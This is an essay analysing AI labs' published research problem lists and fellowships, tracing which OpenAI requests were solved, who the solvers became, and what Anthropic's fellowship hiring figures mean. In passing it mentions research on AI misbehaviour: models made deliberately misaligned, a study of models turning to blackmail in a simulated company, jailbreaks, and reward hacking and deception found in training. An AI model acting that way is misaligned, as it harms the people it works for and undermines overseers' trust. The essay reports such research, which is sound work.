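| Evaluating capabilities | 0 | None |
| Evaluating alignment | 5 | Model organisms, in part |
| Understanding model cognition | 4 | Mechanistic interpretability |
| AI control | 1 | AI control |
| Scalable oversight | 1 | Scalable oversight |
| Adversarial robustness | 2 | Adversarial robustness |
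| Unlearning | 0 | None |
| Interacting agents | 0 | None |

Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. The first zero in the table means little because Arb Research excluded general capability tests from its review. The zero for unlearning is also doubtful, since the review lists Johannes Treutlein both as an Anthropic researcher and as someone working on unlearning. Anthropic therefore seems to have left only one category, interacting agents, largely to others. It published its own work in the remaining five categories in the same year as the list, and Arb Research counts the list as part of Anthropic's public alignment agenda, despite the team's warning.

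This reading works better within individual categories. Under model cognition, Anthropic's team referred readers interested in mechanistic interpretability, which decodes a model's internal algorithms, to the blog of the company's interpretability team, and said there was ample space for other approaches. Anthropic's four publications in this category include its work on tracing the circuits inside models, so it kept a method in-house and asked outsiders to try alternatives.

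Danger also limits which problems a lab can give to outsiders. Anthropic's team wrote that tests of whether models can help to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons belong in secured labs that work with governments. It invited outsiders to test other abilities, such as carrying out original research. Someone who judged Anthropic's priorities only by its requests would therefore underestimate its interest in testing for weapons risks.

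Fellowship projects are stronger evidence of priorities than a list, because a researcher can describe a problem for a list in an afternoon, but a mentor who offers it as a project has to supervise somebody for months. Garg made a similar point in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), calling fellowship projects "more like a bet than a menu". To find out where the field was directing new researchers, Garg labelled by theme the projects and mentors' research areas that four independent fellowships (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) had made public. Such a count has its own bias, because mentors need projects that a newcomer can finish, and a project counts the same whether the mentor thinks it vital or merely convenient.

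Anthropic's fellowship suggests that outsiders get to work on problems the lab considers important, not just leftovers. The company, which refers applicants to the 2025 list, says that fellows investigate some of its "highest priority" safety questions. In practice, mentors pitch projects and fellows choose among them. One fellow developed a method for blocking a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a handful of examples. The method became a key component of Anthropic's safeguards for its more dangerous models. Anthropic's team had described defences that adapt to attackers as a less-explored line of research, so the fellow's problem was both neglected and important to the lab.

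At least three of the 13 publications in the table also came from fellows' projects: a study that tested whether 16 leading models would turn to harmful behaviour such as blackmail in a simulated company, an auditing tool called Petri, and a public version of the circuit-tracing software. Readers can't tell from the titles which work Anthropic did itself and which it did through outsiders. The fellowship also covers subjects outside the list's categories, including AI security and the welfare of AI models. In one security project, fellows built agents that found weaknesses worth $4.6 million in smart contracts, which are programs that control money on a blockchain.

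The list is closer to a record of gaps in subjects where Anthropic is already active. It can help a newcomer find a problem that interests people at the lab, but a problem's absence from the list is very weak evidence that Anthropic doesn't care about it.

The Google DeepMind document closest to a problem list in Arb Research's review is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues, which the review describes as the lab's public alignment agenda. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. An agenda explains a lab's own approach, whereas a problem list asks outsiders for help. Judging by its title, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, by Neel Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind, sounds closer to a problem list. Arb Research found no public alignment agenda at OpenAI, so OpenAI's offers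 to outsiders matter more as evidence of what it wanted.

### OpenAI's offers to outsiders, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in mid-2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years (The Next Web, *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, 2026). Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. When OpenAI offered $10 million in grants that December, its example of the problem was a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, too many for people to check reliably.

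OpenAI listed three main directions: how strong models generalise from weak supervision, interpretability (perhaps leading to a lie detector for AI), and scalable oversight. It also mentioned honesty, adversarial robustness, tests of models, and whether a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects how it reached an answer. OpenAI's own staff had just begun research on the first direction, and the company was paying outsiders to work on it too. Collin Burns, who contributed to the announcement, was the first author of the study that trained GPT-4 with oversight from GPT-2.

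All of these subjects appeared again in Anthropic's 2025 list. By then Leike had moved to Anthropic, where he led a team on scalable alignment. Some of the agreement between the lists may therefore come from people who changed employers, and it would be a mistake to treat the lists as independent judgements about which problems matter.

OpenAI ran the grants with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. According to a comment on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, at least half the money came from his philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Futures. If so, OpenAI contributed at most $5 million. The whole fund could have paid for five of the largest grants or 100 of the smallest. It also covered one-year fellowships for graduate students, worth $150,000 each, half for living costs and half for computing and research.

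In its advice to applicants, OpenAI said it expected a lot of applications. Grantees had to send a short progress email every quarter and make their results public at the end. OpenAI wrote both the advice and the announcement before it chose any grantees, so neither shows how many people applied or how many received money.

The Alignment Project, a later fund that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced with several partners, had £27 million for alignment research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 proposals and announced 60 grantees, so at most 7.5% of the applications succeeded. With that much competition, a lack of good outside proposals was probably not what limited this kind of research.

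OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, five months after announcing the grants, when Sutskever and Leike left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Any one-year student fellowship awarded under the programme would have outlasted the team that designed it. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field based on a table of 323 events, describes the closure as the loss of scalable oversight's main institutional backer. The 2023 list was good evidence of what the team wanted but a poor guide to OpenAI's commitments a year later.

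OpenAI (2026) published its next list on April 6, 2026, when it announced the OpenAI Safety Fellowship. The priority areas included safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable ways to reduce risk, privacy-preserving methods, oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. They did not include interpretability or weak supervision of stronger models, two of the three main directions of 2023. OpenAI now asked about "existing and future systems" rather than superhuman ones. The change fits a company with many products to protect, but OpenAI said the list was incomplete, so the omissions don't prove that it had lost interest in those topics.

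### Whether outside programmes replace in-house work

The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz hours before OpenAI announced the fellowship on social media. According to The Next Web's summary, they reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment and AGI-readiness teams and had dropped safety from the list of its most significant activities in its tax filings. When they asked to speak to researchers who worked on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Farrow drew attention on social media to the fellowship's timing.

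The timing is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives. By the day of the announcement, the company had set the fellowship's dates, prepared an application form and arranged office space at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. That must have taken more than a few hours, so the article itself can't have prompted the programme. But reporters usually put their findings to a company before they publish, so OpenAI may have chosen the day with the article in mind.

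A more serious criticism is that outside programmes replace safety work that OpenAI should do itself. The Next Web observed that the fellowship keeps researchers at arm's length instead of rebuilding the teams OpenAI had lost. OpenAI closed the AGI-readiness team in October 2024 after its leader, Miles Brundage, left, and in February 2026 it disbanded a third team, Mission Alignment, after 16 months. Fellows receive mentoring and credits for using OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems, so they can't easily study unreleased models or how OpenAI trains them, which an in-house team could do.

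OpenAI had not publicly answered the magazine's specific claims when The Next Web published its report. Its best general defence came earlier, in *Strengthening safety with external testing*, which described outside assessors as an independent layer of evaluation "alongside our internal work" that guards against self-confirmation. This is a sound reason to involve outsiders, because a company that checks only its own work may overlook its own assumptions, however many safety researchers it employs. But this argument for outside testing applies less well to a fellowship whose participants do research that employees could also do.

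OpenAI continued to do safety research after it closed well-known teams. In late 2025, Arb Research listed 13 safety publications from OpenAI and several other teams there, including ones for alignment, interpretability and robustness. The Next Web calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, while Arb Research found no named successor, so counting teams by name is a poor way to measure the work. Arb Research also estimated that safety teams made up less than 5% of the staff at each of the five large labs it compared. Figures for the staff and computing power OpenAI devoted to safety over several years would be much better evidence of a decline than its choice of fellowship topics.

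The order of events doesn't suggest that OpenAI simply replaced its in-house team with outside grantees. It offered the Superalignment grants while the team was still working on the same problems, and the team ended after its leaders left, not because grantees had taken over. The criticism is stronger when applied to what the 2026 fellowship can achieve, because a programme that lasts less than five months and gives no internal access can't make up for the loss of a permanent team, whatever OpenAI intended.

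In September 2026 OpenAI also named four areas for outside safety assessors to test and promised to give them access to its models earlier in development, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Like a problem list, this request shows where the company wanted help, though it asked outsiders to check OpenAI's work rather than answer unsolved research questions.

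One of the areas was the safety case, a structured argument that a company is managing an activity's risks adequately. It makes specific claims that evidence can test, and it must state its assumptions and any remaining risk. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up and whether staff followed the conditions in the argument. They would also look for training methods that reward deception or reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues had illustrated reward hacking ten years earlier with a robot that disables its own vision.

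OpenAI also wanted assessors to find out whether its safeguards withstand jailbreaks and stop models from giving people dangerous new abilities in biology and hacking. It offered "grey box" access for this, which usually means partial knowledge of how a system works inside. It also wanted authorised tests of how AI agents behave around access controls and other restrictions under realistic conditions.

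These assessors could examine training in a way that the fellows, without internal access, could not. OpenAI wrote that the assessors should be able to challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions. But under its principles, labs would have time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings and could ask for redactions, so the public may learn less than the assessors.

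## What became of the listed problems and the people who solved them

When OpenAI published its 2018 list, it said the original Requests for Research had "resulted in several papers" but did not name them. Tracing them takes care, because a paper on a listed problem may have been written independently of the list.

The best evidence that a list led to a solution is the solver naming it as the source of the problem. A solution that doesn't mention the list is much weaker evidence, since researchers often arrive at the same question independently. When the lab solves the problem itself, that suggests it cared about the question, but not that publishing it achieved anything. Work finished before the list came out can't have come from it. Even a solver who credits the list might have found a similar project without it.

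This method suits problems with a definite goal. It would be hard to apply to Anthropic's 2025 list, because the list consists mostly of broad directions, such as scalable oversight, and nobody could say which paper had solved one.

### Six of the 14 problems have a linked solution

OpenAI's archive of the 2016 list links to solutions for six problems. Not all of the solutions reached the goal OpenAI had set.

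| Problem | Difficulty (1 to 3) | What the linked work achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 1 | A write-up with code, which is about all the exercise called for |
| Image to LaTeX | 1 | A working model |
| Inverse DRAW | 2 | A version of the proposed model, with a paper |
| Natural Q-learning | 2 | More stable learning on small control tasks |
| Parallel TRPO | 2 | A threefold speed-up on four cores (the goal was fifteenfold) |
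| Atari games from memory | 2 | Preliminary results on three games (the goal was many) |

Solvers did better on the problems that OpenAI rated easier. OpenAI links to solutions for two of the three problems rated 1, four of the nine rated 2 and neither of the two rated 3. It also warned that three problems might have no solution, but two of those, natural Q-learning and Atari from memory, are in the table. So the ratings seem to have predicted which problems would be solved better than the warnings did, though 14 problems are too few to be sure.

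Some of the other eight may have been solved. OpenAI relied on solvers to send in their links, and they had little reason to once it had stopped updating the repository. OpenAI's own staff took up the subject of at least one request, which was for a more data-efficient TRPO. Proximal policy optimization addresses the weakness behind that request by using each batch of experience for several updates instead of one, though that doesn't show that it reached the target OpenAI had set.

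### From pictures of formulas to LaTeX

The clearest success is the LaTeX request. *Image-to-Markup Generation with Coarse-to-Fine Attention* (Deng, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2017) credits OpenAI's request in a footnote. Most of the team was at Harvard.

To get data, the team extracted over 800,000 formulas from the source files of more than 60,000 scientific papers and turned about 100,000 of them into images. The dataset, IM2LATEX-100K, has 103,556 pairs of image and code, and the team set aside 10,354 of these for testing.

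Their model works in three stages. One network converts the image into a grid of numerical features. A second reads along each row of the grid, so that each cell's features also reflect what is to its left and right. A third writes the LaTeX one symbol or command at a time. Before each one, it uses attention to average the features of all the cells, weighted toward the relevant cells.

Going through every cell at every step is slow. The model needs only a small part of the picture to write each symbol, so Deng and colleagues had it select a region on a coarser grid and then process only the cells inside. For example, if a grid of 16 by 64 cells is divided into 32 equal regions, the model compares the 32 regions and then the 32 cells within one of them, for 64 comparisons per symbol instead of 1,024. The team reported only a small loss of accuracy.

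Different LaTeX code can produce the same picture, so a model may be right without matching the original code. Deng and colleagues therefore turned the model's output back into an image and compared it with the original image. The two matched exactly for more than 75% of the test formulas. For handwritten formulas, with only a small set of real examples to learn from, they matched for just over 30%.

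A year later, Singh (2018), a researcher with no institutional affiliation, improved on part of this. *Teaching Machines to Code* also names OpenAI's request as the origin of the problem. Singh's model scored 89% on BLEU, 1.27 percentage points above the best earlier score. BLEU measures how many short runs of words the output shares with the original code. The score isn't comparable with the 75%, because BLEU gives partial credit for an imperfect formula and penalizes a perfect one that is written differently. Deng and colleagues at Harvard had found that reading along the rows mattered a great deal, but Singh left that stage out and concluded that a one-line formula can be transcribed from local information alone.

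This request therefore led to at least two papers and a public dataset, but it is less certain how far it changed anyone's research direction. The list probably gave Deng and colleagues their task rather than their research programme. They also tried their model on small web pages, generating HTML instead of LaTeX, so they were interested in a general method and could have tested it on another kind of markup.

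### Two attempts at Q-learning

Ethan Knight and Osher Lerner of the Nueva School in California worked on natural Q-learning. They wrote in *Natural Gradient Deep Q-learning* (2018) that the list had inspired the paper.

Q-learning is prone to instability because the network learns partly from its own estimates. It estimates how good an action is by adding the immediate reward to its estimate of what will follow, and if the second estimate is too high, the error can compound. The usual remedy is a target network, an older copy of the network that supplies the second estimate and changes only occasionally.

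OpenAI thought a different way of updating the network might also help. Ordinary gradient descent limits how far the network's parameters $\theta$ move in each step, but the same movement can barely affect the outputs in one place and change them drastically in another. The natural gradient corrects for this:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha F^{-1} \nabla L, \qquad F = \beta^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[J^{\top} J\right]$$

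$L$ is the error to be reduced and $\alpha$ is the step size. $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each parameter, and $\beta$ is a constant. Multiplying by $F^{-1}$ shrinks the step in directions where the outputs are sensitive. $F$ has as many rows and columns as the network has parameters, so Knight and Lerner found the step by solving a system of linear equations instead of inverting $F$.

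They tested the method on four control tasks in Gym, searched for good settings and ran the best version ten times on each task. Without a target network, the method did much better than ordinary Q-learning without one, and no worse than ordinary Q-learning with one, but each update took more computation. In the only earlier public attempt they knew of, by Barron and colleagues in 2016, natural gradients made no difference to balancing a pole and gave worse results in a simple grid world.

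OpenAI had warned that the instability of Q-learning might have little to do with the natural gradient. Knight helped to settle that a year later, in a paper that lists OpenAI beside his school as an affiliation. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, worked out what one small update does to all of the network's estimates at once:

$$Q_{\text{new}} \approx Q + \alpha K D\,(T^*Q - Q)$$

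$Q$ is the list of estimates for every combination of situation and action, and $T^*Q$ is the list of targets that the update moves them towards. $D$ reflects how often each combination occurs in the data. The problem comes from $K$, which measures how far training on one combination moves the estimates for the others. Those estimates don't move at all in a simple lookup table, but they move a lot in a neural network, which is how it generalises and also how an error in one estimate spreads to the rest.

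Achiam and colleagues proved that for a simplified, linear version the estimates converge if the spillover is small enough. They admit that this condition is extremely strict. If all combinations are equally common and the program discounts future reward by 1% per step, the total spillover into any estimate can be at most about 0.5% as strong as the effect of training on that estimate directly. Their new algorithm instead cancels the spillover within each batch of data. The natural gradient does something very similar, which explains why Knight and Lerner did not need a target network.

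OpenAI wanted a program that could learn many Atari games from the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the picture on the screen. The linked solution, Sygnowski and Michalewski's *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600*, did this for three games. The paper is dated May 5, 2016, about a month before OpenAI created the repository, so Sygnowski and Michalewski can hardly have got the idea from the list.

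Their results were mixed. Using memory alone, their larger network scored 2,680 on Seaquest, a submarine game, against 1,808 for a standard network that used the screen image. On Breakout it scored 178 against 213. It was slightly ahead at Bowling, where every version played badly. These are the best scores from training runs that varied a lot. When the pair retested their Breakout networks, all of them scored about 30% lower. OpenAI had also asked for one group of settings that worked on every game. Sygnowski and Michalewski found that having their smaller network choose an action half as often raised its score on Seaquest from 1,360 to 2,064 but lowered it on Breakout from 100 to 83, which suggests that a single group of settings would have lowered scores on some games.

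At least three of the six linked solutions (image to LaTeX, natural Q-learning and *Parallel TRPO*) started from the list. Somebody also uploaded an Inverse DRAW program in August 2016 with a link to OpenAI's request, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Inverse DRAW model*. Counting links would overstate the list's influence by at least one solution.

### How close Frans came to a fifteenfold speed-up

The archive's entry for *Parallel TRPO* gives Frans's result as a threefold speed-up on four cores. OpenAI had wanted a fifteenfold speed-up and wondered whether 20 computers would be enough. Both are 75% of a perfect speed-up, so Frans might seem to have reached the goal on a smaller scale.

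The comparison is too generous, because some of the work has to run on one core while the others wait. If that part takes a fraction $s$ of the original running time, then $n$ cores give a speed-up of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}$$

A threefold speed-up on four cores implies that $s$ is 1/9. With the same program, 20 cores would give a speed-up of only 6.4, and no number of cores could give more than 9. To reach 15 on 20 cores, Frans would have needed an $s$ below 2%. His program's true $s$ may have been lower than 1/9, since he blamed his five-core computer for some of the shortfall. He also noted that once collecting experience became quick, he would have to start speeding up the rest of the program.

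Frans also tried to save time by having his program learn from less experience. It collected smaller batches while the reward was rising and larger ones when progress stalled, and it could also adjust the size limit on each update. When it adjusted both, it failed badly on two of three simulated robots. In *Speeding Up TRPO Through Parallelization and Parameter Adaptation*, he traced the failure to random variation, which the program counted as progress, and fixed it by requiring an improvement of at least 5%. This careful work on a hard problem helps to explain why OpenAI was interested in him even though he missed the target.

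### Programs that write programs

No outsider is credited with solving the code-writing problem, which OpenAI described in 2016 as "outside the reach of current machine learning algorithms". The problem's main legacy is a dataset of 5,000 programming challenges. Ethan Caballero had already collected them when OpenAI wrote the request, so the list did not cause that work, but it gave the data a prominent link.

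DeepMind later used part of Caballero's dataset to train AlphaCode, a system it presented in 2022. The project's own notes, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, list the dataset as the source of AlphaCode's training problems from one contest site, CodeChef. Most of the roughly 13,000 problems in the full collection came from a different site, according to *Competitive Coder*, a news summary of the work. AlphaCode could generate millions of candidate programs for a problem and discard those that failed the example tests. It beat roughly half of the human competitors in the contests where DeepMind tried it.

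A dataset from OpenAI's list therefore helped a rival, though it's hard to say how much. DeepMind had far more data from other sources, and AlphaCode would probably have performed about as well without the CodeChef problems.

In September 2025 OpenAI reported that its models had solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where the best human team solved 11. In substance, this achieves one of the special projects Sutskever and colleagues proposed in 2016, an agent that wins programming contests, although they had online contests in mind. Two months earlier, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each reported a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is a broader task than the olympiad inequalities on OpenAI's 2018 list.

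In both cases the labs solved the problem with large general-purpose models that a newcomer working from a problem list could not have trained. If that is typical, a list is a reasonable way to get modest problems solved, but not the most ambitious ones. The 2018 problems are harder to trace than the 2016 ones because OpenAI asked for solutions by email, which leaves less of a public record than a repository.

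### Two solvers who became interns

A separate account, a 2017 WIRED profile reposted by MacSurfer, supports Frans's case. In it, Schulman confirmed the emails about TRPO and said he hadn't realised from them that Frans was in high school, which he learned from Frans's blog. So Schulman formed his first impression from the quality of the questions, before he knew Frans's credentials. Frans was the only intern that summer who neither had a degree nor was in graduate school.

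At OpenAI he worked on helping programs reuse what they had learned. His algorithm helped simulated robots with two and four legs adapt more quickly to new tasks, such as finding their way through a maze. This work is close to the 2016 request about learning across different simulated bodies, which has no linked solution. In effect, OpenAI had used one listed problem to find someone who could work on the subject of another.

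But the internship did not turn into a permanent job. In the timeline on his website, Frans lists OpenAI only for 2017. He went on to Autodesk Research and MIT, and since 2023 he has been a doctoral student at Berkeley.

Knight is the other known case. His career profile on The Org, *Ethan Knight*, lists a research internship at OpenAI during which he contributed to AI safety projects and published two papers. The natural Q-learning paper gives no OpenAI affiliation for him and the 2019 paper does, so he most likely joined after solving the listed problem. The link between his solution and the internship is much weaker than for Frans, because there is no account of how Knight came to apply or what OpenAI thought of his solution. He already had a place in a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, which would have helped any application.

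Knight joined Tesla in 2020 and rose from intern to staff scientist on its driver-assistance system. In 2024 he moved to xAI, Elon Musk's AI start-up. Hetzner (2024) reported in Fortune that Musk said Knight had been about to leave for OpenAI anyway. Musk had a motive to say so, since Tesla's shareholders were watching him move its engineers to xAI. Even if that was true, OpenAI would have been recruiting Knight much more for his four years at Tesla than for a paper from school.

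Both of them were still at school near San Francisco when they took up the problems. Screening is most useful for candidates like them. A lab can judge a Harvard doctoral student from papers and references, but it has almost no other evidence about a 16-year-old, so a working solution changes its opinion far more.

They weren't typical teenagers, however. Frans's father designed computer chips, and when Frans's own computer was too slow for an experiment, Frans used his debit card to pay for time on Google's machines. Olga Russakovsky, a computer scientist at Princeton, told WIRED that getting access to computing power can be a hurdle for school pupils. People without credentials can work on problems from an open list, but they still need money and free time.

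People who worked on a listed problem could also end up at a different lab. Danijar Hafner helped Frans with the TRPO project, and the two planned to update the paper together. While Hafner was an intern at Google Brain in 2017, he and two colleagues built software that runs many simulated environments at once in separate processes (Hafner, Davidson and Vanhoucke, 2017), much as Frans's program did. Hafner seems to have given more help than he received, so he may have learned little from the list.

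### Why the stories don't give a rate

Two solvers became interns, but nobody recorded how many people tried. Ecosyste.ms' *Issues* lists the repository's discussions and proposed changes, which were numbered only up to 44 by November 2024. Some were complaints about broken links, and one demanded free access to GPT-4. Many people must have worked on a problem without posting there. About 600 people copied the repository, but many of them probably never wrote any code.

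Two internships would be a rate of 10% if 20 people made a serious attempt, and 0.3% if all 600 did. The count of two may be too low, since OpenAI could have taken on other solvers who never mentioned the list publicly. Neither figure would be a hiring rate, because neither Frans nor Knight is known to have received a permanent job from it.

Collecting more stories wouldn't show how often a lab takes people who try its list. Suppose 1,000 people try a list and the lab takes 10. Five of those 10 get some publicity, but only one of the other 990 does. A reader who finds all six stories will see that five of the six people got in, or 83%, when the true rate is 1%.

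Publicity can also bring in more people whose attempts go unrecorded. After the WIRED profile, aspiring researchers began emailing Frans for advice. He told the Gunn Oracle that his main advice was "Just go do it." Some of them may have tried a listed problem and given up.

In 2016 OpenAI asked for reports of failed attempts, which could have filled part of this gap. But every solution it links to is at least a partial success, and the entry for natural Q-learning leaves out the negative result by Barron and colleagues. Lerner is an obvious person to compare with Knight, since they went to the same school and wrote a paper together, but the comparison would be informative only if it were known whether Lerner also applied to OpenAI.

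## What fellowship figures say about hiring

A lab that runs a fellowship knows how many people took part and how many of them it later hired, whereas OpenAI lacks such figures for its open lists. Anthropic publishes the share of participants it hired from its Fellows Program. The programme also refers applicants to a problem list, which makes it one of the few routes from a list to a job with published hiring figures.

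### From the list to the job

Anthropic refers prospective applicants to its 2025 list of recommendations for a fuller picture of the research that interests it. Constellation, the Berkeley centre that also provides space for OpenAI's fellows, manages the applications and interviews. In its advertisement for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic told applicants to expect a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion.

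Anthropic's staff decide which projects to offer. The company's 2025 advertisement for a programme lead listed duties that included collecting proposals from its researchers, asking for feedback and coordinating the choice of the best ones. Mentors pitch the projects, and each fellow picks one and works on it full-time for four months. In the United States a fellow gets $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing and other research costs. Fellows mostly use public models and tools, and they aim to publish something at the end, usually a paper. Anthropic doesn't promise anyone a job afterwards, but it tells applicants that strong work may show they would fit in. The programme lead's duties also included helping recruiters place successful fellows.

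Applicants to Anthropic's fellowship don't have to solve a listed problem to get in, and a fellow's project comes from a mentor rather than directly from the list. The list is mainly useful to applicants as a guide to what the mentors care about, which should help in the research discussion. Unlike OpenAI with Requests for Research, Anthropic chooses people first and sees their research afterwards, through a mentor who can tell how much of the work was the fellow's own.

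Anthropic pays a lot for that extra information. The stipend is about $65,000 over four months and the research budget is about $60,000, so each fellow costs roughly $125,000, excluding the mentor's time. If Anthropic hires 35% of fellows, it spends about $360,000 per hire. That figure overstates the cost of recruiting, since fellows also produce research that Anthropic wants, but publishing a problem list alone costs almost nothing.

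The fellowship also excludes some people who could work from a published list alone. Fellows need 40 free hours a week. They must also already have the right to work in the US, the UK or Canada, because Anthropic can't sponsor visas for fellows, though it does for many employees. As a high-school student, Frans would have struggled to qualify.

### How the programme and its figures changed

Anthropic began with a pilot in which 10 to 15 fellows would each work with a mentor for six months from March 2025. The pilot focused on mid-career technical professionals moving into safety research, and Anthropic hoped every fellow would be first or joint first author of a paper by the end. Anthropic's researchers had finished about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, so the pilot formalised work they were already doing.

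Later in 2025 the programme lasted about two months. Fellows whose progress and performance justified it could stay four more months, which gave Anthropic a second round of screening. The standard term is now four months. By spring 2026 Anthropic had added fellowships in security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and societal impacts, and by autumn more than 200 people had taken part.

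As the programme grew, Anthropic changed both the figures it gave applicants and what those figures counted.

| Application deadline | Research output | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| January 12, 2026 | Over 80% in previous cohorts produced papers | Over 40% received a full-time offer |
| April 26, 2026 | Over 80% in one earlier cohort produced papers | 25–50% received a full-time offer |
| October 18, 2026 | Over 65% of all fellows have published work | Over 35% from past cohorts joined full-time |

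Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, attributes the 80% figure, the best-known one for research output, to the first cohort. If that is right, the figure describes only 10 to 15 people, who were probably among the most closely supervised.

Both rates seem to fall during the year, but neither fall has to be real. Recent fellows have had less time to publish. Suppose that 140 of 200 fellows finished a while ago and 80% of them have published, while only 30% of the latest 60 have. The overall rate is then

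$$\frac{0.8 \times 140 + 0.3 \times 60}{200} = \frac{112 + 18}{200} = 65\%$$

even if the latest fellows eventually publish just as often as the others. A fellow can also produce a paper without having published it yet. On the other hand, a larger programme may give each fellow less of a mentor's attention, which would be a real decline. Anthropic could settle this by reporting each cohort separately, a fixed time after it ended.

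The fall in the hiring figure is even less certain, because Anthropic switched from counting offers to counting people who joined. If 40% of fellows got an offer and seven in eight accepted, 35% joined. The October figure also covers only people who joined to work on AI safety, so it might exclude a reinforcement learning fellow who took a job training more capable models. Anthropic doesn't explain how it treats such cases.

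The range of 25–50% in the spring probably reflects differences between cohorts. Small cohorts vary a lot by chance. With 15 fellows and an underlying rate of 35%, chance would typically move the result about 12 percentage points up or down, so a cohort with 25% and one with 47% may not differ in quality.

There are also reasons to expect a real fall in the hiring rate. A company can find room for five of 12 fellows more easily than for 70 of 200. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior technical positions made up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring as its use of AI agents expanded. But the number of junior hires could still rise if the company is growing, and some fellows are well into their careers.

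### How many people Anthropic hired

If Anthropic hired 35% of 200 fellows, it hired 70 people. But Anthropic applied the percentage to "past cohorts" without giving their size. Fellows who started on July 20, 2026 would not have finished their four months until late November, and Anthropic planned another cohort for late September or October. If 60 of the 200 fellows were in unfinished cohorts, the number of hires would be 35% of 140, or 49. Since "over 35%" and "more than 200" are both minimums, a reasonable guess is 50 to 80 hires. Even 50 is far more than the two internships that anyone can connect to OpenAI's 2016 list.

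In its 2025 advertisement for a programme lead, Anthropic wrote that the fellowship and similar programmes had recently led to a majority of the research papers and new hires in its Alignment Science team. This is the share of hires who came through such programmes, whereas the 35% is the share of fellows who were hired. Someone who wanted to join that team in 2025 therefore had good reason to apply for a fellowship.

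But it also makes the 35% harder to interpret. When a team hires mostly through fellowships, people who would have applied for a job there apply for a fellowship instead. They raise the fellowship's hiring rate, even though Anthropic might have hired them anyway.

### If half the hires would have come anyway

Anthropic gives applicants no figures for the people it turned down. Its staff help select the fellows and later decide which of them to hire, looking for similar strengths both times, so part of the hiring rate comes from selection effects.

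Suppose there are 200 fellows and Anthropic hires 70. Suppose also that 35 of those 70 would have got a job there without the programme, through an ordinary application. The effect of the programme on a fellow's chance of a job is then

$$\frac{70}{200} - \frac{35}{200} = 0.35 - 0.175 = 0.175$$

or 17.5 percentage points, half of what the published rate seems to promise. Anthropic's spending per *additional* hire doubles to about $720,000.

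Figures for rejected applicants would not fix this on their own. If Anthropic turned down 2,000 people and later hired 2% of them, the gap between fellows and rejected applicants would be 33 points, nearly twice the true effect. The rejected group includes many people whom Anthropic would never have hired, so its hiring rate is a poor estimate of how many fellows would have been hired without the fellowship. And if the number of openings was fixed, the 35 additional hires took jobs that 35 other people would have had.

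No one could credit the list with all 35 either. A fellow gets a salary's worth of support, a mentor, computing resources and four months to show what they can do. If Anthropic withdrew the list, mentors would still pitch projects and the hiring rate would probably barely change. The list may still matter earlier, by persuading someone to apply or helping them prepare, but the hiring rate covers only people who got in.

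### Comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off

A better method is to compare applicants who only just got in with applicants who only just missed out. Suppose reviewers give each applicant a score $x$ and admit everyone who scores at least $c$. Let $Y$ be 1 if the applicant works at the lab two years later and 0 if not. The effect of admission at the cut-off is the sudden jump in the hiring rate there:

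$$\tau = \lim_{x \downarrow c} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x] - \lim_{x \uparrow c} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x]$$

Someone who scores 70.1 is hardly more able than someone who scores 69.9. If a fellowship's cutoff is 70 and the lab later employs many more of the people just above it than just below it, ability can't easily explain the difference. This method fails if reviewers raise their favourites' scores to get them past the cutoff, so a researcher needs the scores from before anyone made a decision.

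The study also needs more people than one cohort provides. In the example, the rates are 35% with the fellowship and 17.5% without, a difference of 17.5 points. With 30 applicants on each side of the line, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 22 points, so the result would be consistent with no effect. With 100 on each side, the margin falls to about 12 points, which is small enough to distinguish the difference from zero. Anthropic would probably have to pool several cohorts.

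MATS, an independent AI safety fellowship, shows what the method would involve. An unsigned analysis of its selection data (MATS, 2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme. After a first screen, a language model scored applications, and the top 600 or so went forward. Groups of mentors, called streams, then ranked the applicants who had chosen them. MATS made about 120 offers and put 63 people on a waiting list.

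The score needed to reach the last 600 would be a bad cut-off for measuring the programme's effect, because streams almost never ranked applicants who had only just cleared it. Hardly anyone on either side of that line took part, so a comparison there would find no effect however good the programme was. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* explains that three special routes also let some people through with lower scores, so the score alone did not decide who reached the last 600.

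The place to look is inside each stream, between the last people who got an offer and the first on the waiting list. The same reviewers considered both groups and liked them almost equally. Some people on the waiting list will get a place when others decline, so the researcher should compare the groups by the original decision and then correct for who took part. For example, if 90% of the first group and 20% of the second attend, and the first group is 14 points more likely to have a job later, the estimated effect of attending is

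$$\frac{0.14}{0.90 - 0.20} = 0.20$$

or 20 percentage points.

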